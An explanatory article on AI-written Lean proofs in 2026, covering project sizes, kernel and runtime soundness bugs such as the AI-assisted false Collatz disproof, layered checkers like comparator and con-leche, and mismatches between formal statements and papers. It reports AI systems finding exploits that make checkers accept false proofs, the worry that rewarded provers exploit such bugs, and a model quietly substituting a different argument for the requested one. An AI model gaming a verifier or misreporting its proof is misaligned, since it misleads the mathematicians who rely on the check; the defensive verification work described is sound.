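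| Date (2026) | Mathematics | Lines of Lean | Theorems and definitions | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | One graduate textbook, over 500 pages | 130,000 | 5,900 | One week | Gloeckle and colleagues |
| May | 26 textbooks (ATLAS) | 500,000 | Over 45,000 | – | Rammal and colleagues |
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 29,511 theorems, plus about 533,000 helper lemmas | 11 days | Anthropic |
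| November | Stacks Project, about 7,500 pages | About 16 million | – | – | Axiom Math |

### New results that come with Lean code

All the mathematics in the table was known before AI formalized it, but AI systems also write Lean proofs of their own discoveries. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Hales, a Lean version came with the announcement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented results that included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI's model formalized each argument after finding it. At Anthropic, Claude often writes the Lean code while still looking for a proof, and seems to use the finished parts to test its ideas.

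OpenAI's largest release came on October 6, with 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI describes "many" of the proofs as formalized and promises to add more.

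Counts of the papers with Lean code differ, partly because the collection has grown. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162, or 22%, on October 8. In a post of November 12, Buzzard gave two figures that do not match, possibly because they come from different dates. He put the share at "around 45%", which would be about 325 papers, but also referred to 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% if each belonged to a different paper. By either figure, more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

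Buzzard also finds that in about 38 of the 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves around 250 papers, or 35%, with a formal version of their main result. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

### Why line counts mislead

The Kepler proof has 500,000 lines and took about 20 work-years, an average of 25,000 lines per work-year. At that rate, the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would have taken 520 work-years. Finishing it in 11 days was impressive, but this comparison overstates the achievement because much of the code is padding.

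Software generated about 2.5 million of the lines as boilerplate. Agents also proved each card separately, so they often proved the same lemma more than once. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Without the boilerplate and the copies, roughly 8 million lines remain, or 320 work-years at the Kepler rate.

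Pruning could shorten the Fermat proof further. Math Inc. generated about 500,000 lines for a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and later pruning cut this to about 200,000. Even at a tenth of its size, the Fermat proof would still represent about 50 work-years at the Kepler rate. The gain in speed is very large, but line counts are too crude to measure it. The comparison also counts labor for people but elapsed time for the AI agents, dozens of which worked at once over 11 days.

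Line counts are no better for comparing how much mathematics two projects contain. Gloeckle and colleagues' agents wrote about 260 lines for each page of their textbook, while Axiom's wrote about 2,100 for each page of the Stacks Project. Harder mathematics and wordier code may each explain some of that difference. Even the size of a single library is uncertain. Rammal and colleagues report 500,000 lines for ATLAS, but Machine Heart's *How Meta’s AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens* reports over 630,000.

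The Fermat proof has more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, but it covers far less mathematics. It proves several famous theorems only in the special cases that Wiles's argument needs, without the generality that Mathlib aims for.

### What an ordinary mathematician can do

Mathematicians no longer need a company's resources to formalize their own papers. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer a basic set of prompts for a coding agent in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026). They write that the prompts work for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from results in Mathlib. When they began in February and March, they had to design special workflows and tools for the agents, but most of these are now unnecessary.

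The condition about Mathlib excludes many papers, because research often depends on earlier results that nobody has formalized. A mathematician with such a paper would have to formalize those results too, or find them in a library like Axiom's. The guide is meant for people who want to verify a result rather than write polished code for Mathlib.

Users still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in their paper. Taylor, who had little programming experience, found that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to do this with confidence. To practice, he and his colleagues had a language model translate a theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle mistake, and then tried to spot the mistake.

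Taylor and a co-author formalized two of their papers within a month, and more than a dozen others in their field have since done the same. Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Checking each part in Lean as he goes lets him take more risks with the next.

A few people with ordinary AI subscriptions can now formalize some well-known theorems. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude plans to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

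## How far a Lean check can be trusted

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof also relies on the logic, software and hardware behind the check. On Xena, Buzzard describes two opposite reactions to AI-written Lean code, both of which he thinks go too far. Some people assume that a paper with Lean code must be correct. Others reply that Lean has had a soundness bug (an error that lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false) and that AI systems will exploit such bugs when rewarded for it.

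How far a Lean check can be trusted depends a great deal on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, but it wasn't written to get around the checker. A malicious one misleads the user, exploits a bug or attacks the computer. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever their developers intended. Most soundness bugs don't threaten honest proofs, because an author would have to trigger one by accident in just the right way.

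### From the logic down to the hardware

The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for a verification result to hold. The table lists its layers for a proof that the official kernel checks once, with the logic at the top.

| Layer | What it does | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Says which steps of reasoning are valid | If the rules contradict each other, every statement has a proof and every correct kernel accepts it |
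| Kernel | Applies the rules to a proof term | A missing check lets a false proof through |
| Compiler and runtime | Turn the kernel's source code into a running program and manage its memory | The kernel gives a wrong answer although its source code is correct |
| Operating system | Loads files and keeps programs apart | Another program changes the proof, the kernel or the reported result |
| Hardware | Carries out the instructions | A flipped bit turns a rejection into an acceptance |

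The lower layers, such as hardware, are the least worrying if nobody has designed the proof to trick the checker. A random memory error will usually crash the kernel or make it reject a good proof, and the user can repeat the check on another machine. Repeating the check would not expose a fault in Lean's logic, even with a different kernel.

The table omits the elaborator and tactics because the kernel checks what they produce, but they still run on the user's computer. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean compiles the file, and every tactic is a metaprogram. A malicious metaprogram can do anything the user's account allows, and if it runs in the same process as the kernel, it can alter the kernel's memory. So the kernel protects users from bad tactics only if it is isolated from those tactics.

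### What is known about the logic

Gödel proved that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so logicians compare systems with each other. They compare Lean with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the assumption that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from anything smaller by the usual operations on sets. The assumption is needed because Lean arranges types in an endless series of universes, `Type 0`, `Type 1` and so on, each a member of the next, and set theory must have a set large enough to represent each universe.

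Werner's work shows that a type theory like Lean's can prove this version of set theory consistent, and Carneiro built a model of Lean's type theory inside this set theory. The two systems are therefore equiconsistent, meaning that a contradiction in either would give a contradiction in the other.

Equiconsistent systems can still prove different theorems. For example, adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC gives a system that, by Gödel's theorem, is consistent if ZFC is. Yet the new system proves something that ZFC does not, and that is false if ZFC is consistent. In October 2026, Bresolin and Mamino showed in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean and the extended set theory do prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in second-order arithmetic, so if Lean's logic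 proves it, set theorists who accept the inaccessible cardinals can prove it too.

All this concerns the logic on paper, and Lean 4 differs from the version Carneiro first analyzed. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) explains that his earlier consistency proof does not directly cover two features of the new kernel, nested inductive types and an extra rule for structures. He also found an error in his earlier proof of unique typing, the claim that an expression has essentially only one type. The consistency result survives because the model can be built without unique typing, but proving the kernel's code correct requires some form of it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) mentions rumors that AI has now completed the missing theory, though nobody has published it.

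### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's record is worse, and its best-known failure involves the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

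On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository containing an AI-assisted disproof of the conjecture. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it. Nanoda is a kernel that rechecks proofs exported from Lean. Chris Bailey wrote it in Rust, independently of the official kernel.

The disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, not on anything specific to the Collatz conjecture. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. According to De Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

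The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is one that a user defines by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as in this definition of a tree:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

Each tree consists of a node with a list of smaller trees. To work out how to reason about `Tree`, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a copy of `List` specialized to trees. Suppose the outer type were instead a type of labeled boxes, which takes a label as a parameter but never uses it in the contents of a box. Such a parameter is called a phantom. When the kernel made its copy, it dropped the phantom parameter without checking it. An expression with the wrong type could therefore go undetected there, and Kumar's proof used one to derive a contradiction.

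A user could not have triggered this bug by accident, because Lean's elaborator checks the parameter in ordinary code and reports the error. A metaprogram had to send the faulty definition straight to the kernel. The fix makes the kernel check these parameters itself. A later change, listed in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), also makes the kernel reject definitions in which the new type appears with parameters other than its own.

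Nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that reads a field from a structure, such as the first half of a pair, also names the structure's type, and the old nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the position that the official kernel never inspected, so both checkers missed the error. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and Bailey's current version already rejected the proof.

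It is unclear how the AI came to combine the two bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested to de Moura that models strong enough to find such bugs had become available around that time.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the exploit worked even through Lean's comparator, the recommended way to check suspicious proofs. Comparator then used only the official kernel, according to an earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

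### More bugs in the kernel and the runtime

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his repository, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes it as less serious, because a metaprogram could exploit it only from inside the kernel's process, where there were already more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. The bug could not be exploited against Comparator.

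After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI ran an AI system specialized in cybersecurity on the kernel, and this led to six more corrections. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the mistakes as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness issue, and lists no known soundness problem for the other two. One of the soundness bugs was as serious as the Collatz bug, because it also affected people who used comparator with the official kernel alone. In that bug, the kernel failed to recognize that some expressions for universe levels could be equal to `Prop`, the universe of statements.

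De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, after a wider search for soundness bugs. Lean's release notes describe faults from this period, including one that made both the official kernel and nanoda accept an invalid proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, which is harmless as long as data can't be extracted from a proof. For example, "some number is greater than 2" has one proof that uses 3 and another that uses 5. If a program could extract the number, the equality of the two proofs would imply 3 = 5. The kernel has a check to prevent this, but when it could not determine whether a value was a proof, it treated the value as if it weren't one and skipped the check.

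Another fault was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object to know when it can free the object's memory. The counter had 32 bits, so a program that created billions of references could make it overflow. The runtime might then free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. The kernel's source code contained no logical error here, so a proof about that code alone would not have revealed the problem.

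The runtime also matters if a proof uses native evaluation. Normally the kernel does any calculation in a proof itself, step by step. To save time, a user can instead compile the calculation, run it and have Lean accept the answer as an axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. For a very large starting position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed its usual check marks. The company found the problem while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Lean's developers fixed the memory error in about three hours and the remaining mismatch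 five days later.

Breitner also saw a spike in reported bugs in other proof assistants, and people using Claude found seven in Rocq. He attributes the spike to better AI models, which is plausible since many of the reports credit one. The bugs may have been there for years. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, so the worry about dishonest provers is still mostly theoretical.

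### Paulson's objection to stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case within days. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that Lean's whole approach to checking is wasteful. Isabelle and the HOL systems follow a design by Robin Milner in which a theorem is a special kind of value that only the kernel's functions can create, so the system does not need to store its proof. Lean builds and keeps a full proof term for each theorem, partly so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and independent checking did not catch the error in the Collatz case either.

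De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, defends proof terms on security grounds. Some people had suggested restricting metaprograms to prevent the Collatz exploit. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, and no restriction on the elaborator prevents that. With proof terms, users can export a proof from the process that ran untrusted code and check it with a clean kernel elsewhere. He also points out that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. Running the current nanoda would have caught it.

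The bugs from that summer support each side in part:

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (Collatz) | Accepted the false proof | Accepted it in the older version, rejected it in the current one |
| Universe levels (found with OpenAI's help) | Vulnerable, even through comparator | Not vulnerable |
| Data extracted from a proof | Accepted the false proof | Accepted the false proof |
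| Overflowing reference counter | Vulnerable on machines with enough memory | Does not use Lean's runtime |

De Moura reports that nanoda caught all six mistakes that OpenAI helped find. In most of these cases, a fresh copy of the official kernel in a separate process would have been enough. The universe-level bug is the clearest example of a second kernel making a difference, but even then an AI search found the bug and nanoda rejected the bad proof afterwards. Paulson's historical claim may therefore still be true. Independent checkers could be useful even so, because few people had seriously attacked proof assistants before 2026 and the checkers may not have been properly tested.

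Paulson's other complaint, that Lean's kernel does too much, is better supported. Isabelle's developers construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel, from a few basic principles. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot make the system inconsistent. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in. Carneiro lists three features that Lean 4 added to the kernel for performance: arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and a direct way to read fields from structures. Nested types caused the official kernel's Collatz bug. Nanoda's bug and the bug that both kernels shared were in the reading of fields.

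The Lean FRO seems to have partly accepted this argument. Arthur Adjedj is carrying out a plan to simplify the kernel's logic and is also writing simpler kernels. In August, Breitner released a tool that rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, together with proofs that the result behaves as it should. This is close to what Isabelle has always done. Breitner, however, thinks that the worries about the theory of nested types are exaggerated and that the difficulty was the complicated bookkeeping in the code.

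### Comparator and lake check

Comparator separates the person who states a theorem from whoever proves it. The user first writes a challenge file, which contains the statement and a `sorry` where the proof belongs. For the earlier toy example about even squares, the file would contain the definition of `IsEven` and these lines:

```lean
theorem even_squares (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
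    IsEven (m * m + n * n) := by
  sorry
```

An AI system then submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, a closed environment that should keep code from reaching the rest of the computer. It exports the proof terms as plain data and checks them outside the sandbox, where the solution's metaprograms cannot interfere.

Comparator first confirms that the statement matches the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses. It would reject a solution that redefined `IsEven` so that every number counted as even. The chosen kernels then check the proofs, and comparator confirms that the proofs use only permitted axioms. Since the Collatz case, users can run comparator with the `--paranoid` flag, which brings in several kernels. The Lean manual says to always use this flag when a proof may be malicious.

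Lean 4.35.0 introduced `lake check`, a command in Lean's build tool, Lake, for people who want to recheck their own project and have no separate challenge. According to De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the command exports the whole project and runs it through a stripped-down version of the official kernel inside a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a copy of the official kernel with a stricter memory manager. To guard against faults like the overflowing counter, this memory manager stops the program when memory becomes corrupted instead of letting it continue to a wrong answer.

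Writing a new kernel is no longer a large project. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed three dozen checkers, written in languages that include COBOL and Fortran. The site tests whether each one accepts valid proofs and rejects 97 invalid ones, including variants of the summer's exploits. Checking Mathlib takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda about 16 minutes, and the fastest entry about one minute.

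The kernels provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche, and several of the Arena's fast checkers appear from their names to derive from nanoda. Carneiro's lean4lean copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, so it had the Collatz bug too. Developers who start from the same understanding of the rules can also make the same mistake separately, as those of the official kernel and nanoda may have done with data extracted from proofs.

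### Kernels that come with a proof

Developers can prove that one checker never accepts a false statement, instead of collecting more checkers. Carneiro has worked on this for years with lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, which lets him state and prove theorems about its code in Lean too. In 2024 it could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, but the proof of its correctness was far from finished. De Moura expected in October 2026 that Carneiro would finish within a few months. Developers should learn a good deal about the official kernel from the proof, since lean4lean follows its C++ code closely. De Moura believes that Carneiro would have discovered the Collatz bug when he reached the relevant part of the proof.

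Breitner didn't want to wait, so on July 30 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. In the checker's proofs, a set [e] represents each Lean expression e. Whenever the checker found that e has type t, it would also prove that [e] is a member of [t]. When it simplified e to e′, it would prove [e] = [e′]. As in the design Paulson defends, only a small inner system could create theorems. The checker handled a sizable part of Mathlib but was too slow, because it had to carry so many extra statements and repeat so many type checks.

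Breitner gave up on that version and produced con-leche, a kernel with a single proof covering everything it could ever accept. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In that model, `False` corresponds to the empty set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set.

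Con-leche provides this guarantee while using about half as much processor time as the official kernel on Mathlib. But in the Arena's tests it declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones, so it cannot yet replace the official kernel for every project. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

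Con-leche's proof covers its source code but not the compiler and runtime needed to run it. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then proved in Lean, with a tool called Aeneas, that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime might make con-leche accept something false, but Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bug. A proof that passes both checkers is therefore well protected against such bugs.

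### What still rests on trust

The consistency proof for con-leche is a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. If that kernel has an undiscovered bug and Claude's proof depends on it, the proof guarantees nothing. This circularity is the usual objection to a system verifying itself, but other kernels can reduce the risk by checking the same proof. One of the Arena's test cases is named after con-leche and seems to be an export of its code and proof. Nanoda accepts it, as do most of the kernels that can handle an input of that size. For the guarantee to fail because of a kernel bug, all of them would have to accept the same faulty step.

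Gödel's theorem sets a limit that adding more kernels cannot remove. Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and a proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency without such an assumption would show that Lean is inconsistent. The Lean manual also lists some practical assumptions, namely that the code connecting comparator's parts works, that the sandbox is secure, and that the challenge file is written correctly. An attacker may well find the sandbox easier to break than the kernels.

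Size is a more immediate problem. External kernels read a project as a single export file, which is 5.9 GB for Mathlib's 2.5 million lines. When someone changes one theorem, the kernels have to recheck the whole export. Comparator took 15 hours to check Anthropic's Fermat proof, and De Moura mentions a repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem that is almost four times as long, at over 50 million lines. If time and memory grow in proportion to the number of lines, comparator would need more than two days and over a terabyte of memory to check it.

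Lean users have begun to propose libraries of over a billion lines. At Mathlib's export size per line, the export file for such a library would exceed two terabytes. De Moura says the current approach does not scale this far. For now, the largest AI-written projects are the hardest to check independently. The Lean FRO is working on a more compact binary format and on incremental checking, which would let an external kernel recheck only what has changed.

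### Three mechanical tests

Someone who receives an AI-written proof can run three tests without understanding any of its mathematics:

1. **The code compiles.** The user builds the project from its source files with `lake build`, in a sandbox. Compiled files from the author are not a substitute, because an attacker could have tampered with them.
2. **The proof uses only the standard axioms.** The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Trail of Bits proof fails here, since its list includes a fourth entry with `native_decide` in the name. A hostile file could change what the command prints, so for an untrusted proof it is safer to let comparator inspect the axioms.
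3. **A second kernel agrees.** The user runs `lake check --paranoid`, or comparator with the same flag if there is a challenge file. The kernels must be up to date. Kumar's false disproof got past a version of nanoda that was only a week old.

Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet checked OpenAI's 722 papers systematically in this way, although he had no reason to expect failures.

Kernels can disagree even when a proof is valid. Some decline inputs with features they don't support, and others run out of time or memory. In the Arena's tests, lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs. De Moura asks users to report any disagreement to the Lean FRO, since it could mean a bad proof or a bug in one of the kernels.

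## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof can pass all three mechanical tests and still prove the wrong theorem. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the sentence in the paper. As Liehr and colleagues explain to beginners, a successful check means that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The reader still has to work out what the statement means.

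### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem on Xena, mentioned earlier, comes to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It is false because `ℕ` includes 0, while Fermat's claim is about positive whole numbers. Requiring c to be positive would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement has to exclude 0 for both a and b:

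```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It needs no condition on c. If a and b are positive, the left side is positive too, so c cannot be 0.

Buzzard's version is a fairly safe mistake because it is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will find out. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the translator had confused "for all n" with "for some n":

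```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∃ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ ∀ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat proved the case n = 4, which is enough to establish this version. A short proof of it would pass every kernel and use only the standard axioms, but the result would have the name of a far harder theorem.

### When Mathlib lacks the definitions

Anthropic's Fermat proof has 13 million lines, but the theorem it proves is short and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Many other theorems are much harder to state. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, relates the topology of certain geometric spaces to the smaller shapes inside them that polynomial equations define. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which does not yet define some of the objects involved, such as the cycle class map. A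 mistake in any of these added definitions could change what the Lean statement means.

Axiom's classification of finite simple groups has the same problem on a smaller scale. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list, and the definitions needed to understand it take up about 5,600 lines. They cover all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

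This is less circular than it sounds, because a wrong definition often makes a theorem false. Suppose a mistake made the code for the Monster, the largest sporadic group, describe some other group. The real Monster would still be a finite simple group, but it would be missing from the theorem's list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it without a soundness bug.

The proof wouldn't catch extra groups in the list, though, because the theorem would still be true, only weaker. In an extreme case, one entry might be so broad that it covered every finite group, which would make the theorem trivial and also hide the mistake in the Monster. People checking the definitions should therefore look especially for entries that include too much.

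An open problem such as the Hodge conjecture has no proof to provide this kind of evidence. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a Google DeepMind collection of formal problem statements, calls it "notoriously difficult" to state a problem correctly without also proving it.

### Lean code that covers part of a paper

A Lean theorem can be correctly stated and still not be the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. This is the case for about 38 of OpenAI's October papers that came with Lean code. One of them claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality from 1960 between the multiplicities of two related rings, where multiplicity measures how singular a ring is. The paper claims the result without restrictions on dimension, residue field or characteristic. Buzzard finds that the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, though he still calls that an impressive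 achievement.

OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem of each paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published the collection before some of the formalizations were finished. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes the code for OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis is another such case.

In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They construct exotic four-spheres, spaces with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the papers also claim infinitely many. A single exotic sphere disproves the conjecture, so Lean has checked the most important result,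 but the claim of infinitely many depends on the written papers.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked proof

Even if the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, the two proofs may differ, so Lean code that compiles doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the simple inequality that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They asked ChatGPT to write a wrong proof of it in Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned code that compiled, because it had quietly used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

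When a step in the written proof fails, the easiest solution may be to find a different argument. An AI system will tend to do this if its developers judge it only by whether the code compiles.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative of φ in a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The lemma limits the size of φ and its derivatives in terms of those of F:

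```
Paper:  φ up to its m-th derivatives  ≤  C × (F up to its (m + 4)-th derivatives)
Lean:   φ up to its m-th derivatives  ≤  K × (F up to its (m + 5)-th derivatives)
```

Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k. Solving for φ can multiply a wave's size by about 1 + |k|, while each extra controlled derivative of F divides the bound on that size by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves' contributions shrink like 1/|k|³, fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth derivative, so the Lean lemma is weaker than the paper's.

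The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure, used to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method. Unlike the paper's bound, it includes a term for how quickly the difference between the two velocities changes from place to place.

These differences do not cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it is correct, and they don't say that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. The Lean proof doesn't use the four-derivative estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants to know whether solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up can therefore rely on the Lean proof.

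But the Lean proof does not check the written one. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in other work or learn from the argument has to check the lemma in the usual way. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as essentially an appeal to authority. He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

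### Harder than any computational problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, "harder than any computational problem". They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials and selects one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ). It defines a number, here called `least`, as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(`least` + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

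The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if `least` exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, it does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. Lean will still accept a translation along these lines, where `NoSolution n` means that p = 0 has no solution for that n:

```lean
noncomputable def least : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (least + 1)

theorem square_r : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
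```

The function `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 by convention if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes `least` to be 0 and r to be 1, and proves a fact about a number that the textbook failed to define.

Bastounis and colleagues consider a translator that always either translates faithfully or correctly refuses to translate. For each polynomial, it would have to determine whether `least` exists. They prove that no program can do this for every polynomial with nine or more of the unknowns x₁, …, xₖ. This holds even if the program can consult an oracle that solves the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

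They then add alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions to the definition, and each extra alternation makes the problem harder. They use "any computational problem" to mean any problem that programs can solve by taking some fixed number of limits. One limit means that a program keeps revising its guess and eventually settles on the right answer. No single number of limits is enough for all their examples.

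The theorem rules out a translator that succeeds on every possible text, but it does not predict how often a translator will fail on real papers. The halting problem is unsolvable in the same sense, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. A human translator would also have no general method for these textbooks.

A translator could avoid the impossibility result by sometimes leaving a case undecided. Bastounis and colleagues say that a translator must admit there are many cases it cannot resolve. In their example, it could state the existence of `least` as a separate lemma and mark the proof as `sorry`. The gap would then be visible, and proving the lemma would be ordinary mathematics, since an author who defines the smallest number with some property is normally expected to show that one exists.

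The paper seems to have received no detailed published reply. Its practical warning is more convincing than its impossibility theorem. Lean has many conventions like the one for `sInf`, and a translator who relies on one can easily hide a gap by accident.

### How often statements are wrong

Formal statements can be unfaithful even when experts review them. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 statements that includes 1,642 open problems. An audit of 100 of these statements found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for solving an easier problem than the real one.

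Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements across the whole collection. The paper sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean reads the code differently than the contributor expected | 9 | Misplaced parentheses change what the limit applies to |
| A Lean operation or definition has unexpected behavior | 103 | In the natural numbers, 2 − 5 is 0 |
| The translation omits or changes something | 140 | A condition in the source is missing |
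| The source leaves a convention unstated | 23 | A question about large N becomes one about every N |
| The source misreports the original problem | 15 | "At most ℵ₀" becomes "exactly ℵ₀" |
| The source itself has a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

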